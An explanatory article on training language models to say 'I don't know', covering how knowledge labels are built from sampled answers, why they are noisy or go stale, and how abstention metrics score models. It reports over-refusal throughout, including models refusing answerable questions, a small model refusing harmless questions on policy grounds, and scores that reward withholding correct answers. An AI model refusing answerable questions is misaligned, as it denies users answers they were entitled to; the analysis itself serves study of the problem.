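# Noisy and out-of-date "known/unknown" labels in training language models to abstain

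## How a model's own answers become labels for saying "I don't know"

Abstention training teaches a language model to answer the questions it is likely to get right and to reply "I don't know" to the others. Researchers call such a reply a refusal, which here does not mean turning down a dangerous request. The training needs examples of both behaviours. Developers can't simply read a model's weights to find out which facts it has stored, so they ask it thousands of questions whose answers they already have, grade the replies, and label each question "known" or "unknown". These knowledge labels can be wrong from the start, because each rests on a handful of answers, and they can become wrong later, because the training that uses them also changes what the model can answer.

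Without training of this kind, models tend to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. They attribute such errors partly to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once has little basis for predicting it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Guessing persists because most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so of two otherwise identical models, the one that always guesses scores higher.

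Some tests now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) does this for factual questions, and separately measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the test and answers 79% of the questions correctly, which leaves about one in five that it either refuses or gets wrong.

### From sampled answers to training examples

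The labelling method dates from 2023 and 2024. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives its general form. The method measures how often the original model answers a question correctly. If that share reaches a threshold, the method leaves the answer unchanged; otherwise, it replaces the answer with "I don't know". *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) works this out in detail for Llama-2-7b-chat, Meta's seven-billion-parameter chat model, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset.

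The question "What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" has the reference answer "physics". The model first answers it without help. A language model draws its reply from a probability distribution one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the same question can produce different replies. Cheng and colleagues collected ten replies to each question, and a program graded each one by checking whether the reference answer appeared somewhere in it. On a subset of TriviaQA, this kind of matching agrees with human graders about 90% of the time. It makes some obvious errors. For example, a reply that calls DuBridge a physicist does not contain the word "physics", so it is marked wrong unless the list of accepted answers allows for it.

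Suppose that eight of the ten replies pass. The share, 0.8, is an estimate of the model's success probability on this question, meaning the chance that a given checkpoint (the weights as saved at one moment of training), under a given prompt and sampling setting, answers correctly when it tries. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines the quantity as the average correctness over every reply the model could give, each weighted by its probability, and approximates it with $k$ samples:

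$$\hat p(q) = \frac{\text{number of correct replies to } q}{k}$$

Cheng and colleagues set the threshold at 1.0 in their main experiments, so a question counts as known only if all ten replies are right. The DuBridge question, at 0.8, is therefore labelled "unknown", though a threshold of 0.5 would have made it "known". The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal.

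The label determines which reply the model learns to give. For a known question, Cheng and colleagues used one of the model's own correct replies, whereas the general recipe keeps the reference answer. For an unknown question, they used a fixed sentence that begins "This question is beyond the scope of my knowledge". The training example for the DuBridge question therefore contains that sentence and no longer includes "physics".

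What remains is supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way to teach a model from examples. The developer presents a question together with a target reply and adjusts the weights so that the target becomes more probable. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the tokens of the target reply, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the current one, and $\theta$ for the weights. The loss is small when the model gives every token of the target a high probability. Nothing in the formula refers to what the model knows. That information enters only through the choice of target. Each step on the DuBridge question makes the refusal more probable, and since the probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, the other replies together, "physics" among them, lose what the refusal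 gains.

Cheng and colleagues made ten passes over 78,899 training questions, saved a checkpoint after each pass, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. The labels stayed the same throughout.

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which is slightly earlier, uses a simpler labelling method, with only one answer per question. If the answer matches the reference, the question goes into the "certain" set. Otherwise, it goes into the "uncertain" set. With a success probability of 0.8, the DuBridge question would go into the "certain" set about four times out of five and, by chance, into the "uncertain" set about one time in five.

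The main form of R-Tuning trains the model to answer and then say whether it is sure, rather than to refuse. The target in both sets is the reference answer, followed by a question about whether the model is sure and then "I am sure" or "I am unsure". If the DuBridge question is in the uncertain set, its target contains "physics" and ends with "I am unsure". This method uses every reference answer and shows the user both the answer and the warning. However, training on "physics" may well teach the model the fact it is learning to express doubt about.

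In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the answer to an uncertain question with one of sixteen stock phrases, such as "It is not known". This is close to what Cheng and colleagues did. In one example, an ordinarily fine-tuned model gives DuBridge's field as music, while the model trained on the replacements replies that it does not know.

They also tried labelling questions without grading the answers. The model answers each question ten times, and entropy measures the spread of its answers, $u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of replies that give answer $j$. Ten identical replies have an entropy of zero. The half of the questions with the highest entropy becomes the uncertain set. This method needs no reference answers, but it counts a model as certain when it gives the same wrong answer ten times. Even so, models trained on these labels mostly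 ranked their right answers above their wrong ones at least as well as models trained on graded labels did. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, another design of the period also has the model answer repeatedly, but grades the replies and adjusts the target to the share that is correct.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta also used this idea. Meta had Llama 3 write factual questions about snippets of text, sampled its answers, and had it grade them against the snippets. Where the answers were consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training target. The stated principle was that this stage of training should make a model "know what it knows" rather than try to add knowledge.

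### Correct answers lost to refusals

The models trained this way refused too often. Cheng and colleagues tested theirs on 11,313 TriviaQA questions outside its training data. The labels marked 45.05% of all the questions as known, but the fine-tuned model answered only 28.57% of them all correctly. On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the labels marked 24.65% as known, and the model answered 15.93% correctly.

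Zhu and colleagues, who call the problem over-refusal, cite these pairs, not quite correctly, as a fall in accuracy from 45.05% to 28.57% and from 24.65% to 15.93%. The higher figure in each pair is the share of questions on which all ten sampled answers were right, which Cheng and colleagues present as an upper bound for the trained model. The original model would presumably also have answered correctly many questions that it got wrong once or twice in ten tries, so its accuracy was probably above 45.05%, and the real loss larger than the pair suggests.

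On TriviaQA, the model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly and 6.00% wrongly. It refused the rest, which consisted of 46.19% labeled "unknown" and 19.24% labeled "known". The model thus refused more than two in five of the known questions. In exchange, the answers it did give were fairly reliable, with about 83% correct.

Some of the damage comes from the way supervised fine-tuning uses the labels, and a different training objective can undo part of it without changing the labels. Cheng and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of replies, one better and one worse. For a known question, the refusal is the worse reply, so the model is explicitly trained not to refuse. With labels made the same way, correct answers rose back to 39.30%, while refusals of unknown questions fell from 46.19% to 38.59%.

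The replacement variant of R-Tuning shows a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions. When trained to abstain, the model attempted 44.11% of the questions and got 85.95% of those right, or about 38% of all the questions. After ordinary fine-tuning, with no refusals, it got 63.72% of all the questions right. The accuracy of attempted answers alone would show a large improvement from training to abstain, even though the model answered fewer questions correctly.

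Abstention training can still lower answer accuracy. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared two models, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, with versions that had no abstention training. Correct abstentions rose steeply, to nearly 90% for both, but answer accuracy fell from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. These models had learned to abstain whenever the retrieved documents lacked the answer, so their losses are evidence about abstention training in general and only weak evidence about knowledge labels. For fine-tuning on the model's own correctness, *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) still names two dangers, refusing too often and inventing answers. *KARL* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning instead, objects that the labels are static and fit only one model.

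### Labels that do not match the model

Label noise is a mismatch between the label used in training and the correct label. Suppose volunteers sort 10,000 photographs into dogs and wolves, and mark 500 huskies as wolves. The loss then penalises a classifier for labelling any of those 500 photographs correctly. The correctly marked dogs may outweigh these errors. If they don't, the classifier learns to call new huskies wolves, and it learns this more easily because the errors follow a pattern.

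If a known question is labelled "unknown", the loss penalises the model for a correct answer. Labelling an unknown question "known" trains the model to state confidently something it could not reliably have produced.

Unlike the label on a photograph of a husky, a knowledge label is true or false of a particular model, and it can become wrong as that model trains. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on labels taken from two other models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Baichuan2-7B-chat. Correct answers on TriviaQA dropped from 28.57% to 18.35% with Mistral's labels and to 8.85% with Baichuan's, and over-refusals rose from 19.24% of the questions to 27.68% and 36.37%. The mismatch between labels and model may not explain the whole change, because both borrowed sets contained many "unknown" labels, and a model that sees more refusals in training will refuse more often whether or not the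 labels suit it.

Fine-tuning can also change which questions a model answers correctly. The LLaMA model that Zhang and colleagues tested on ParaRel got 37.79% of the questions right before any fine-tuning and 63.72% after ordinary fine-tuning. Part of that gain may only be practice with the format of the questions, but whatever the cause, "unknown" labels taken from the original model would be wrong for many questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly. A stale label is a knowledge label that fitted the checkpoint it came from but no longer fits the model in training.

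Zhu and colleagues separate the two problems in a similar way. Dynamic conflict, their term for staleness, occurs when the model becomes able to answer a question but its target is still "I don't know". Static conflict exists before training begins and occurs when questions that the model represents in nearly the same way have opposite labels. Both labels may be right, so this is not strictly label noise, but it can also lead the model to refuse questions it could have answered.

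Cheng and colleagues' results show some such mismatches. The label "known" applied to 45.05% of the test questions. The fine-tuned model refused 19.24 percentage points of these and attempted the other 25.81. But it answered 28.57% of all the test questions correctly, so at least 2.76% were labeled "unknown" and still answered correctly. The model may have become able to answer some of these during fine-tuning. It may already have been answering others correctly nine times out of ten, which was not enough to count as known under a threshold of 1.0.

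## What a knowledge label should be true of, and how refusals are scored

A label is noisy only if it differs from the correct label, so identifying noise requires a definition of the correct label. For the question about Lee DuBridge's field, "known" could mean that the original model, which supplied the label, usually answers correctly. It could also mean that the fine-tuned model would answer correctly, or that the fact is stored in the weights even if the model seldom produces it.

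The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes what a model expresses from what it stores. A model's outward boundary includes whatever it gets right on every wording that researchers try. Its parametric boundary includes whatever is stored in its weights that at least one wording can elicit. The two can differ greatly. For example, *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions for which a model internally ranks the right answer above every wrong one but almost never writes it.

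A label used to decide when a model should refuse should record whether the model would answer correctly, not whether its weights store the answer. A refusal replaces the reply the model would otherwise have given. If that reply would have been wrong, the user loses nothing, even if the weights contain the right answer. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) reach a similar position for practical reasons. They consider only whether a model can answer a given question correctly, because developers rarely publish their training data and models can't always use what they have learned.

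That leaves the original model and the fine-tuned one. The label should describe what the fine-tuned model knows, because nobody uses the original once the fine-tuned model is deployed. This is awkward for developers, who have to write the labels before the fine-tuned model exists.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Success probability is a number between zero and one, and turning it into a label takes a threshold. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and a refusal earns nothing. A model with success probability $p$ can expect

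$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p - c(1-p)$$

points from trying. This is more than zero exactly when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one ($c = 1$), the threshold is 0.5. It rises to 0.75 for $c = 3$ and 0.9 for $c = 9$. The DuBridge question, with a success probability of 0.8, is worth answering if $c$ is below 4.

Kalai and colleagues choose the threshold $t$ first, state it in the prompt, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the same rule solved for $c$. (For $t = 0.75$ their preprint lists a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), puts the rule on a different scale, giving 1 for a right answer, $t$ for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing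 by $1-t$ converts it to the earlier scale.

Published labelling thresholds imply very different penalties for a wrong answer. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right. That threshold of 0.1 suits a $c$ of about 0.11. Cheng and colleagues required all ten to be right, which no finite $c$ would justify. A question that the model gets right half the time is thus "known" by the first standard and "unknown" by the second. Neither label is an error, because the standards reflect different views of how heavily to penalise a mistake.

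The rule determines which label is right, but models that are told the rule may not follow it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, stated thresholds to twelve checkpoints of open models with three to eight billion parameters. The models' refusals depended on the prompt's wording and hardly at all on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased refusals, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points.

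Wording can also change what a model appears to know. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that adding an "Unknown" option makes models abstain on problems they can solve, so a measurement of what a model knows has to specify the format. The sampling setting matters too. Zhu and colleagues made their TriviaQA labels by showing the model three worked examples and randomly sampling ten replies, but they tested it with no examples and always took the most probable next token. In the test, a model gives the same reply every time, so its success probability on a question can only be zero or one. The labels and the test therefore measured different quantities even before training.

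The label should therefore be "known" if the final checkpoint's success probability exceeds $c/(1+c)$ under the prompt and sampling settings that people will use, and "unknown" otherwise.

### Why a stale label counts as a noisy one

Given this definition, the argument that staleness is a kind of label noise is short:

1. The right label is the one that fits the final checkpoint.
2. The recorded label comes from the original checkpoint.
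3. Fine-tuning moves the success probability of some questions across $c/(1+c)$, upwards or downwards.
4. For those questions the recorded label differs from the right one, and that is what label noise means.

The second premise describes the standard recipe. The third has to be measured, and average gains in accuracy don't settle it, because with $c = 1$, a question whose accuracy rises from 0.1 to 0.3 still has the right label. The first premise is the most open to disagreement, and two hypothetical questions can test it.

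Suppose the original model answers a question correctly two times in ten, so with $c = 1$ the label is "unknown". Fine-tuning on related questions then raises the success probability to 0.9. Each refusal by the fine-tuned model gives up an expected $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ points, but would still count as correct if judged by what the original model knew.

Suppose the original model answers a question correctly nine times in ten, but training on other material lowers its success probability to 0.3. The label is still "known", so it trains the model to answer, although the expected score of answering is now $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. The old label could still be defended for judging honesty, because the fact may remain in the weights and forgetting is different from dishonesty. Yang and colleagues make this distinction, which seems fair, but the user still gets a wrong answer seven times in ten.

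Both cases support the first premise, at least when the label is used to decide when to refuse. The question learned during training also raises a difficulty, because its label affects the final model. Its success probability reached 0.9 even though the training target was a refusal. If the label had been "known", the training would have included the answer and produced a slightly different model.

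### Labels that affect their own truth

The main objection to correcting stale knowledge labels is that there is no fixed truth to recover. A husky is a dog whatever label volunteers give it, but whether a knowledge label is right depends on the final model, which the labels help shape. Correcting the labels and training again produces another model, for which another set of labels may be right.

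The objection rules out a truth that holds whatever labels the developer uses, but a set of labels may still be correct for the model trained on it. To check, a developer can train on the labels, measure the resulting model's success probabilities, and label the questions again. If the new labels match the old ones, the labels are correct for the model they produced, and the labelling is a fixed point of the procedure.

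For a single question, with all other labels held constant, let $p_K$ be the final success probability if the label is "known" and $p_U$ the final success probability if it is "unknown". Let $t = c/(1+c)$.

| | $p_U \le t$ | $p_U > t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $p_K > t$ | Either label is self-consistent | Only "known" is |
| $p_K \le t$ | Only "unknown" is | Neither is |

If the label hardly affects the model's ability to answer, $p_K$ and $p_U$ are almost equal. Unless they are very close to the threshold, both fall on the same side of it, and the question has one right label. The objection therefore matters only to the extent that labels change the ability they describe.

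Where training on the labels does change the model's success probability, both labels may be self-consistent, because "known" teaches the model the answer and "unknown" leaves it untaught. It is also possible that neither is, which would require training on the answer to lower the success probability and training on the refusal to raise it. That is hard to imagine for one question alone. But with thousands of questions that affect one another, repeated relabelling could cycle without settling.

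A labelling can be self-consistent and still worthless. If a developer labels every question "unknown" and trains until the model refuses everything, new samples taken with the same prompt will contain no right answers, so every question will be labelled "unknown" again. *KARL* reports that reinforcement learning can drive a model into much the same state. Part of the fault lies in the measurement, because success probability refers to what happens when the model tries to answer, and this model never does. Moon also used a prompt that tells the model never to abstain. Such a prompt would uncover the questions that the model can still answer, but not those whose answers the training has actually suppressed.

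The opposite extreme is also a fixed point. If a developer labels every training question "known" and trains the model on the reference answers until it has memorised them, the labels become correct for those questions, but the model learns nothing from them about when to refuse a new one.

The same structure occurs wherever a prediction influences what it predicts, as when a lender forecasts default, raises the interest rate, and so makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model stable if it has the lowest possible error on the data that results from its own use, so that retraining returns the same model. The paper notes that stable models may not exist. When predictions affect the data strongly, finding one can also be computationally hard, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026). *Incentivizing honest performative predictions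 with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a procedure whose fixed point depends on where it starts. These results concern prediction in general, so they make similar problems plausible in abstention training but don't show how common they are.

A stable model also need not be the best one, and the same is true of a self-consistent labelling. The natural way to choose among self-consistent labellings is by average score on new questions at the chosen $c$. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so any model whose right answers earn more points than its wrong answers lose does better.

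A developer could even stop requiring labels to be true and judge them only by how well the trained model scores. A false label that improved the model would then be a good label, and the scoring method allows this. But the developer would have to train a model on each set of labels to compare them, whereas measuring success probabilities at least suggests which labels to change.

### Scores that take "known" from the original model

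The same problem arises when researchers test the finished model. To judge whether it refused a question it should have answered, they need a label for that question, and they usually take this label from the original model too.

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, sort test questions into what they call an abstention confusion matrix. *Purging the Gray Zone* uses the same matrix.

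| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong | Fine-tuned model refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (original model right) | $N_1$ | $N_2$ | $N_3$ |
| Unknown (original model wrong) | – | $N_4$ | $N_5$ |

They then compute two F1 scores. An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of attempted answers that are right, $N_1/(N_1+N_2+N_4)$, and recall is the share of known questions that the model still gets right, $N_1/(N_1+N_2+N_3)$. For abstaining, precision is the share of refusals that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions that the model refuses. This gives

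$$F1_{ans} = \frac{2N_1}{2N_1+2N_2+N_3+N_4}, \qquad F1_{abs} = \frac{2N_5}{N_3+N_4+2N_5},$$

and the overall score, $F1_{rel}$, is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F1_{rel} = \frac{2 \cdot F1_{ans} \cdot F1_{abs}}{F1_{ans} + F1_{abs}}.$$

The dash in the table stands for questions that the original model got wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. They count nowhere. Two models that Zhu and colleagues invented to test such scores show the effect. Their imaginary original model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 50 wrongly. Two fine-tuned versions of it, M1 and M2, behave as follows:

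| | Known: right / wrong / refused | Unknown: right / wrong / refused | All: right / wrong / refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 30 / 10 / 10 | 0 / 10 / 40 | 30 / 20 / 50 |
| M2 | 25 / 10 / 15 | 5 / 5 / 40 | 30 / 15 / 55 |

M2 gives as many right answers as M1 and fewer wrong ones, so it is better if mistakes matter at all. Yet its $F1_{rel}$ is lower, at 0.656 compared with 0.686 for M1. If M2 refused the five questions that it had learned, its score would rise to 0.662, so a model can score higher by withholding correct answers.

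In real experiments the missing cell can be large. An and Xu's method uses reinforcement learning to train a model to say whether it is sure of its answer. On ParaRel, Llama3-8B-Instruct answered 48.8% of the test questions correctly before this training and 59.4% after it, so at least 10.6% of the questions must belong in the missing cell. R-Tuning scored higher on $F1_{rel}$, 79.0 against 74.3 out of 100, although its model answered only 40.5% of the questions correctly. R-Tuning may still be the better choice where mistakes are especially harmful, but $F1_{rel}$ can't show this because it leaves out a tenth of the questions. An and Xu do say that their scores require knowing what the model knew before training.

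Yang and colleagues had drawn up a fuller table two years earlier, with nine cells because the original model may also refuse. Some cells are for questions the model learned or forgot, but their honesty score makes little use of them. The score averages the refusal rate on questions that neither model answers correctly with the share of the original model's correct answers that the fine-tuned model does not turn into refusals. Yang and colleagues left newly learned answers to future work and tracked forgetting through plain accuracy. Their score also puts M1 slightly ahead of M2, at 0.8 against 0.794. Zhu and colleagues object to all scores of this kind, arguing that training changes the model, so the division into known and unknown should change with it.

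One repair would be to take the test labels from the final model by asking it each question twice, once normally and once with a prompt that forbids refusing. If it refuses the first time and answers correctly the second time, that is over-refusal in the literal sense. This method requires one extra run over the test set, and it is imperfect because the second prompt may also change the answer. Moon compared refusals with such forced answers, and some of the conclusions depended on how the analysis treated answers that differed between prompts.

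### Scores built from totals

Other scores use no label for the individual question. Let $C$, $W$ and $R$ be the shares of test questions that the model answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses, so that $C + W + R = 1$. The Reliability Score, or Rely, which *KARL* uses, is

$$\text{Rely} = (1-R)(1-W) + R \cdot C.$$

Replacing $1-W$ by $C+R$ simplifies it to

$$\text{Rely} = C + R(1-R).$$

The score adds $R(1-R)$ to the share of correct answers, where $R$ is the share of questions the model refuses. This bonus grows until the model refuses half the questions, then shrinks. If a model already refuses more than half, turning a wrong answer into a refusal therefore lowers its score. An and Xu give the extreme case of a test containing only questions that nobody could answer. A model that refuses all of them scores 0, while one that refuses half and invents answers to the rest scores 0.25.

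The fault also appears in ordinary tests. In *KARL*'s results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, R-Tuning gave 24.8% correct and 18.4% wrong answers, while RLKF, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies, gave 28.7% correct and 40.6% wrong. RLKF scores higher on Rely, at 50.0 against 49.3. But it gives only 3.9 points more correct answers and 22.2 points more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.18 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

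Zhu and colleagues proposed the Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS) to avoid such results. They treat each model as a point, with its correct rate as one coordinate and its wrong rate as the other. Write $C_0$ and $W_0$ for the rates of the original model. THS takes the cross product of the fine-tuned model's point with the original model's point, and divides it by the cross product of a perfect model's point, $(1, 0)$, with the original's:

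$$\text{THS} = \frac{C\,W_0 - W\,C_0}{1 \cdot W_0 - 0 \cdot C_0} = C - W\,\frac{C_0}{W_0}.$$

The imaginary original model has $C_0 = W_0 = 0.5$, so the ratio is 1. THS is then $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$ for M1 and $0.3 - 0.15 = 0.15$ for M2. These match the published values and rank the two models correctly.

In its simplified form, THS is the score from the decision rule, with 1 point for a right answer and $-c$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is $C_0/W_0$. If the original model never refuses, the threshold $c/(1+c)$ equals $C_0$, the original model's accuracy. So THS rewards answering whenever the chance of success is above that accuracy, which is unrelated to the harm a mistake does. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct began with 40.3% correct and 59.7% wrong on Natural Questions, so a wrong answer there loses 0.68 points. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it began with 80.6% correct and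 19.5% wrong, so a wrong answer loses 4.1 points. THS can rank methods that start from the same model on the same test, but it is hard to interpret across models or tests.

Publishing all three rates is simpler and lets readers apply their own $c$. Any two of the rates determine the third, but one alone can mislead. In the *DeclineCraft* tests, the smaller Trust-Align model had a high rate of correct abstentions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. Of the 395 it refused, the same model without abstention training had answered 43.2% correctly. A high refusal rate may also be an effect of the prompt, as when Moon raised the rate from 20% to 91% with a single line. Since a model can make its answers more accurate by giving fewer of them, fair comparisons between methods use equal coverage (the share of questions answered).

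Even the three rates don't show which answers changed. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) compares ways of making a model abstain on questions about images. On one test set, the EmbLoRA method had higher net accuracy because it corrected some wrong answers, while ReFrain abstained correctly more often and kept every previously correct answer. A hospital that had already checked the old answers might well prefer ReFrain, but it would need losses and corrections reported separately to know that. The rates also go out of date, much as the labels do. When further training had changed the model's answers, the same procedure for deciding when to abstain caught 61.94% of the questions the model should have abstained on instead of 67.85% at its strictest setting, and 74.05% instead of 80.56% at a looser one.

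## Labels that are wrong before training starts

A knowledge label can be wrong before fine-tuning starts. The developer wants to know whether the model's success probability exceeds $c/(1+c)$, but has only a few replies to one prompt, each graded by a program. With so few replies, the measured share of correct answers varies by chance. A faulty grader or an unsuitable prompt also biases that share in one direction, and collecting more replies doesn't remove that bias.

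### Chance in ten replies

If replies are independent and each is right with probability $p$, the number of right replies $X$ among $k$ follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(X=m)=\binom{k}{m}p^m(1-p)^{k-m}$$

Take a question with $p=0.4$ and a penalty of $c=1$. Its right label is "unknown", because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. A developer who draws ten replies and marks the question "known" if at least half are right will mislabel it with probability

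$$P(X\ge 5)=\sum_{m=5}^{10}\binom{10}{m}\,0.4^m\,0.6^{10-m}\approx 0.37.$$

For a question with $p=0.1$, the same sum gives about 0.002. Under this rule, then, the errors gather near the threshold.

The 37% error rate is only slightly lower than the 40% from labeling with a single reply, as R-Tuning does. Much of the error comes from ties. In 20% of cases, exactly five replies are right, which is enough for a "known" label under the rule. Requiring six would cut the error to 17%, but it would raise the chance of wrongly labeling a question with $p=0.6$ "unknown" from 17% to 37%.

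Other rules err in other directions. The last three columns give the probability of the label "known" under each rule:

| Success probability | Right label ($c=1$) | Any of ten right | At least five right | All ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | unknown | 65% | 0.2% | about 0% |
| 0.4 | unknown | 99% | 37% | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | known | over 99.9% | 83% | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | known | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |

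If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, almost all the labeling mistakes from the "any" rule of Yang and colleagues are false "known" labels, and almost all those from the "all" rule of Cheng and colleagues are false "unknown" labels. Both rules suit other penalties better but are still noisy. For example, if the threshold for "known" is 0.1, a question the model answers correctly with probability $p=0.05$ should be "unknown", but the "any" rule marks it "known" 40% of the time.

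Labeling errors close to the threshold also do the least harm. With $c=1$, answering the 0.4 question loses 0.2 points on average compared with refusing, while answering the 0.1 question loses 0.8. Multiplying these losses by the chance of the error gives an expected loss of 0.07 points for the 0.4 question under the "at least five" rule and 0.52 for the 0.1 question under the "any" rule. A badly chosen rule can therefore do more harm than a small sample.

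Drawing more replies reduces this kind of error. With a hundred replies, the 0.4 question gets the wrong label less than 3% of the time, but a question at 0.48 still gets it about 38% of the time. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions into five classes by whether a model's answers are consistent and whether they are correct. In a trial with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about cancer treatments, the classes settled only after about a hundred replies per question, spread over twenty wordings. Two classes should need fewer, but a hundred replies to each of Cheng and colleagues' 78,899 training questions would total almost eight million. A developer could avoid most of those replies by drawing more than ten only when the share of correct answers in the first ten is close to the threshold. Training on the measured share itself, instead of a label rounded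 from it, avoids the rounding, but the share still varies by chance.

Labels based on entropy can be wrong even when they are computed from many replies. Xiao and colleagues compare two models that each choose among the same three answers. The first model gives the answers with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the second with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Both have an entropy of about 1.37 bits, so an entropy rule treats them alike. But if the first of the three answers is correct and $c=1$, only the second model should answer.

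### Lucky guesses

Some correct answers are guesses. *Inside-Out* sorts 24 types of factual question by how easily a model could guess the answer, and classes seven as easy to guess. A person's spouse could be any of billions of people, but there are only about 200 capital cities, and some professions are much more common than others. A model that picks at random among four options each time has a 0.25 chance of being right. The "at least five" rule would label such a question "known" 8% of the time, and the "any" rule would do so 94% of the time.

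A model can make the same guess every time. It might answer "physics" for every scientist it has no information about, and it would then be right about Lee DuBridge ten times out of ten. "Known" is the correct label for that question, since the model would answer it correctly. But the same guess is wrong for unfamiliar biologists, so questions about them are labeled "unknown". The model may barely distinguish these questions from the one about DuBridge, yet they have opposite labels, which is the static conflict that Zhu and colleagues describe. Xiao and colleagues test whether a model's answers differ from uniform guessing, which catches a model that guesses at random but not one that always makes the same guess.

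### Right replies that the grader rejects

*Inside-Out* tests two graders against 1,080 hand-checked answers. Exact matching, which accepts an answer only if its text is the same as the reference after some tidying, found just 19% of the correct answers to questions about manufacturers, 20% for spouses, 35% for authors and 40% for record labels. Its overall accuracy was still above 98%, because wrong answers far outnumbered right ones. The other grader, a 14-billion-parameter language model, found practically all the correct answers, and between 91% and 100% of those it accepted were correct. These figures appear to count each distinct answer once, rather than every reply. Since the usual form of a name probably comes up most often, exact matching may reject a smaller share of correct replies than the percentages above suggest.

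Suppose that a grader accepts a right reply with probability $s$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. As the number of replies grows, the share it accepts approaches

$$\tilde p = sp + f(1-p).$$

The DuBridge question has $p=0.8$. If half of the right replies say "physicist" and the grader looks for "physics", then $s=0.5$. With $f=0$, the measured share is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so a threshold of one half wrongly labels the question "unknown". Sampling a thousand replies would make this wrong label more certain.

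*TruthRL* (2025) offers direct evidence from abstention training. It uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal. When a rule-based grader replaced the language model that normally decides which answers are right, the trained model refused most questions. Its score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, fell from 37.2 to −3.6. The formula suggests why. With $f=0$, the expected reward for answering is $sp-(1-sp)=2sp-1$, so answering pays only if

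$$p>\frac{1}{2s}.$$

If the grader recognises 60% of right answers ($s=0.6$), answering is better than refusing only when the model's probability of being right is above 0.83. If the grader recognises fewer than half, refusing is better however much the model knows.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found that graders based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of verdicts. But two graders that rely on the same wrong reference answer will agree on the wrong verdict. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) screened parts of AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of when models should abstain, and found 17.2% of the labels suspicious in one part and 11.1% in another. Those labels record whether a question can be answered at all, so the rates don't carry over to trivia questions, but better grading would not remove errors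 of this kind.

### What the prompt allows the model to show

A labelling prompt may ask for a bare answer, or for a form with fields for the decision, the confidence and the answer. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know2Guess*, tried both on the same 1,080 test questions. With the form, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, refused 67% of the questions on policy grounds, including harmless ones. It answered only 8% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with about 29% with a plain prompt, a figure inferred from its score. Llama-3-8B did better with the form, getting 41% right, compared with about 35% inferred from its plain-prompt score. Labels collected with one prompt would therefore be wrong for many questions asked with the other.

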